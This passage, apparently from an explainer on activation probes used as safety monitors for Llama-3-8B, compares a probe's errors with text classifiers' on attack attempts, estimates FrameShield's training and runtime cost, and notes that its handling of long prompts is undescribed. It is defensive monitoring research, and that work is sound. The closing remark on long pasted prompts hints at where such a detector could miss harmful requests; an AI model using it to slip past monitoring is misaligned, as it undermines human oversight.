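Probes also make different mistakes from text classifiers. On Anthropic's collection of attack attempts, the scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two text classifiers' scores. This suggests that activations add some information, or at least that the probe uses the same information differently.

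A probe outputs only a number, while a language model used as the detector can also output a description of the hidden goal, which helps a person reviewing the flag or hearing an appeal. A company can also change what the language model flags by editing its instructions, whereas changing what a probe flags requires new labelled examples and retraining.

### What FrameShield would cost

Training ReDAct takes about 4 GPU-hours per layer, or about 128 GPU-hours for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, but a company would not need every layer. FrameShield-Last uses only the final layer, which takes about 4 GPU-hours, and FrameShield-Crit is limited to the second half of the model, which takes about 64.

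Running FrameShield adds roughly 0.03% to the computation Llama-3-8B does for each token. Most of the extra work is multiplying an activation of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 512 columns, which takes about 4 million operations. Llama-3-8B itself needs about 16 billion operations per token.

Long prompts could raise the training cost. Training a probe directly on long prompts cost the Gemini researchers 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They avoided most of that expense by changing how the probe combines tokens. Farzam and colleagues describe how ReDAct splits each token's activation, but not how FrameShield turns a prompt's tokens into one score. Whether the detector catches a harmful request could depend on that method when users paste in whole manuscripts or code repositories.
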